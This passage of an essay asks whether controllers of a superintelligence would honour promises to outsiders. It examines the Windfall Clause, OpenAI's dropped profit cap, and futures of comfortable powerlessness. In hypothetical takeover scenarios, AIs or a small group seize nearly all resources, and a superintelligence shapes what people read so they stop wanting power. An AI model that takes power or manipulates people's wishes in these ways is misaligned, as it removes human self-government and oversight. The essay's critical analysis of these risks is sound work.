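A contract might be harder to escape. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. The share would rise as a company's profits grew relative to gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Portion of that slice the company donates |
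|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion, which comes to about $488 billion a year.

The promise costs a company little when it signs, because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company had a 1% chance of earning them by 2060 and would then owe the same sum every year forever. After discounting for the long wait, they put the promise's present cost at about $650 million, 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

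If the controllers' profits made up all of world output and they honoured the clause, they would give away nearly 47% of it. After 100-fold growth, that share would give everyone about 47 times today's average income. A company could therefore commit itself to far more generosity than slight altruism would produce, at the cost of an ordinary donations budget.

But the company would owe the most under the clause when it was best able to escape it. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that a company making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the clause for that year alone, and its leaders by then might not be the ones who signed. If the clause's drafters had spent $10 million making it watertight, the company could outspend them a million to one.

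Leike looked for a court case that lopsided and couldn't find one. When McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990, it reportedly spent several million dollars, while they spent about £30,000 over ten years. That ratio was still below a thousand to one, and the campaigners lost. A commenter replied that extra spending on lawyers soon stops helping, because the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge.

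*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that a developer would probably find it cheaper to break the contract than to honour it, because courts are unlikely to award damages as large as the loss. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried that companies would deliberately flout the clause, and thought the clause alone probably could not solve that problem. All these objections assume that courts still have some power over the company, but a group that controlled a superintelligence could ignore a court's ruling.

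### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI built its promise into its corporate structure. In March 2019 it announced that its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and that its nonprofit would own everything above the caps (OpenAI 2019). If it succeeded, it expected to create far more value than it would owe investors and employees. It added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

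Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and their share of the returns reached $100 billion. Under the cap, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $99 billion. The more successful OpenAI became, the closer the nonprofit's share would come to 100%. Alexander thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. When OpenAI said it wanted to change the structure, he feared that investors would capture the gains from superintelligence and buy off everyone else "by funding some hospitals or something".

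The cap lasted about six years. In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in a letter that the company would move to ordinary shares (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the cap had made sense when it seemed there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. OpenAI completed the change that October. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. The foundation appoints the company's board and will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

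The new arrangement could get money to the nonprofit much sooner than the cap would have, which is better for people who need help early. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) describes it as "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". But the cap was most valuable if one company ended up with nearly everything, which is the outcome outsiders have to worry about. Altman's reason for dropping the cap was that there would be many companies. If one developer came to dominate, that reason would no longer hold, but investors would still own their uncapped shares.

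Even 26% would be more than enough to make everyone comfortable in a vastly larger economy, if the Foundation spent it on that. It has first committed $25 billion to curing diseases and reducing the risks of AI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It had held most of those assets for only two months, and much larger grants have followed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion over the previous eight months.

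OpenAI changed the promise openly and with its board's approval. The attorneys general of California and Delaware discussed the plan with the company for nearly a year, and it decided to leave the nonprofit in control after talking to them and to civic leaders. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over its change of course, and a jury rejected his $150 billion claim in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Outside officials preserved part of the original promise because OpenAI needed their cooperation, but a group that controlled superintelligence would not need anyone's cooperation to rewrite a promise to outsiders.

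After a takeover, a promise would bind the controllers only if they still felt bound by it or if the superintelligence enforced it. Alexander suggests that the US government ask AI companies to change their models' instructions so that, in a conflict, the models obey the government instead of the company. Developers could likewise write a promise to the outsiders into those instructions, but they would have to do it before anyone gained sole control, and in a form that the winners could not remove.

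### A tiny share of the universe

Even a gift that lasted forever would leave outsiders with very little of what exists. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that AIs will probably let humanity live well but keep nearly all of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies for themselves. Its author expects people's lives to be excellent within those limits, because a superintelligence could use the resources set aside for them about as well as physics allows. It could even leave some problems unsolved so that people still had meaningful challenges.

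The author also sees no reason for such AIs to mistreat people. Farm animals suffer as a side effect of producing meat, but a mature superintelligence would want nothing that people produce.

However, people would lose the chance to grow, because with so little matter and energy, nobody could ever become as capable as the AIs in charge. Their resources would also run out eventually, and sooner than a larger share would.

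One LessWrong commenter applied this last point to human oligarchs. Let E be the energy that outsiders own and c the amount each person uses in a year. If N people live for T years each, then:

N × T = E / c

If twenty people kept 99% of the universe for themselves, E and N × T would both fall to a hundredth of what they could have been. Either a hundredth as many people could live, or each could live a hundredth as long, perhaps 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The commenter compared this to rich people sending soldiers to take all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter. The commenter thought the shorter lifespan would feel just as unfair to the people dying at the end of it, even though the difference seems unimportant now.

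A slightly altruistic controller might give away far less than 1%. If outsiders got only a millionth of the universe, the same calculation would give each of them 10 million years of life instead of 10 trillion. How bad that loss is depends on how much the later years are worth. Someone who values every year equally would lose almost everything, while someone who values each doubling of an 80-year life equally would lose about 20 of a possible 37 doublings and still have 17 more than anyone has today.

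Others see nothing wrong with one person owning a galaxy while another has a very comfortable income, as long as political and economic institutions are stable. But if one group controlled superintelligence, outsiders would have no institutions of their own to keep the arrangement stable.

A commenter on the disempowerment essay also doubted that AIs would keep people comfortable but powerless. The commenter argued that AIs that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share power. But the range of generosity between those outcomes is wider than this suggests. A controller might use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, and would have to be 100 million times more generous to hand over a tenth. Some controllers, though, might share power without being especially generous, because they thought people had a right to govern themselves.

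### A comfortable life without influence

Rudolf Laine's best case is a "more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway". In a passage that Alexander quotes, Laine imagines that everyone lives well, perhaps forever, but ordinary people can no longer affect anything beyond their own social circle. AIs write better poetry and philosophy, so nobody cares what a person makes unless they know that person. The important families are those with a relative who did something before superintelligence arrived, such as an uncle who worked at OpenAI. Children grow up knowing that they can never matter as much as their parents' generation did.

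Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that society would feel so frozen. The galaxy has about 400 billion stars and the world has about 3,000 billionaires, so most people might live on worlds where everyone is about equally rich. The biggest gap might be between generations. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would soon have $25 million, far more than people born later could save. People could also move into virtual worlds and be as important there as they liked. But outsiders would need the controllers' permission for any of this, so these replies are more reassuring if property rights are secure.

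Alexander's worries about oligarchy are more about freedom and democracy than poverty, though they also include inequality and the meaning of life. In *Open Thread 415* he urges readers to "fight heroically" against oligarchy. Someone can therefore accept everything he says about moons and still think that rule by a small group would be a disaster.

Defenders of the argument can reply that most people would choose this life over the one they have now. Billions of people already live under governments they cannot vote out, and they do so without the lavish income. Many migrants to Qatar accept fewer rights in return for modest wages. An outsider would never lose a child to malaria or spend decades in a job they hated, and might think that one vote among millions was a small thing to give up.

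The reply is probably right about many people, especially the poorest. But migrants can usually go home if they regret their decision, and outsiders couldn't. The comparison with today's world also favors the controllers, because the same superintelligence could make everyone rich without a small group in charge. People offered both futures would have much less reason to choose the one in which they had no say.

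### Comfort, wishes and freedom

If a good life means health, pleasure and freedom from want, then under this argument everyone else would have nearly all of it for as long as the gift lasts. Machines can supply these things in abundance, and the controllers would give up almost nothing they would miss.

A second view is that people's lives go well when they get what they want. Outsiders could satisfy most of their private wishes, such as learning the violin or seeing Saturn. But many people also want things for the wider world, such as an end to factory farming, a future for their religion, or a fair society for their grandchildren. The controllers would decide all of these things, so an outsider's wish would come true only if the controllers shared it or chose to grant it.

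People may also stop wanting what they can't have. After a few generations, outsiders might have no interest in politics and say truthfully that they were satisfied. A superintelligence that chose what they read and watched could speed this up. Outsiders would then score very well on this measure, partly because someone else had shaped their wishes.

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a third view, that people are free only if they don't live at anyone else's mercy. His example is Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald lets his wife Nora do almost anything she likes. Pettit thinks Nora is still unfree, because she depends on Torvald's goodwill. By this standard the gift provides no freedom, however large or lasting it is, because the controllers could always take it away. They could make outsiders free only by giving up the power to take it away, and the argument gives them no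 reason to do that.

Even someone who cared only about comfort would have a practical reason to want that freedom. If outsiders could veto any decision to end the gift, and this cut the yearly risk of losing it from 0.1% to 0.01%, the gift would last 10,000 years on average instead of 1,000. But a controller who paid for outsiders' comfort might still refuse them a veto.
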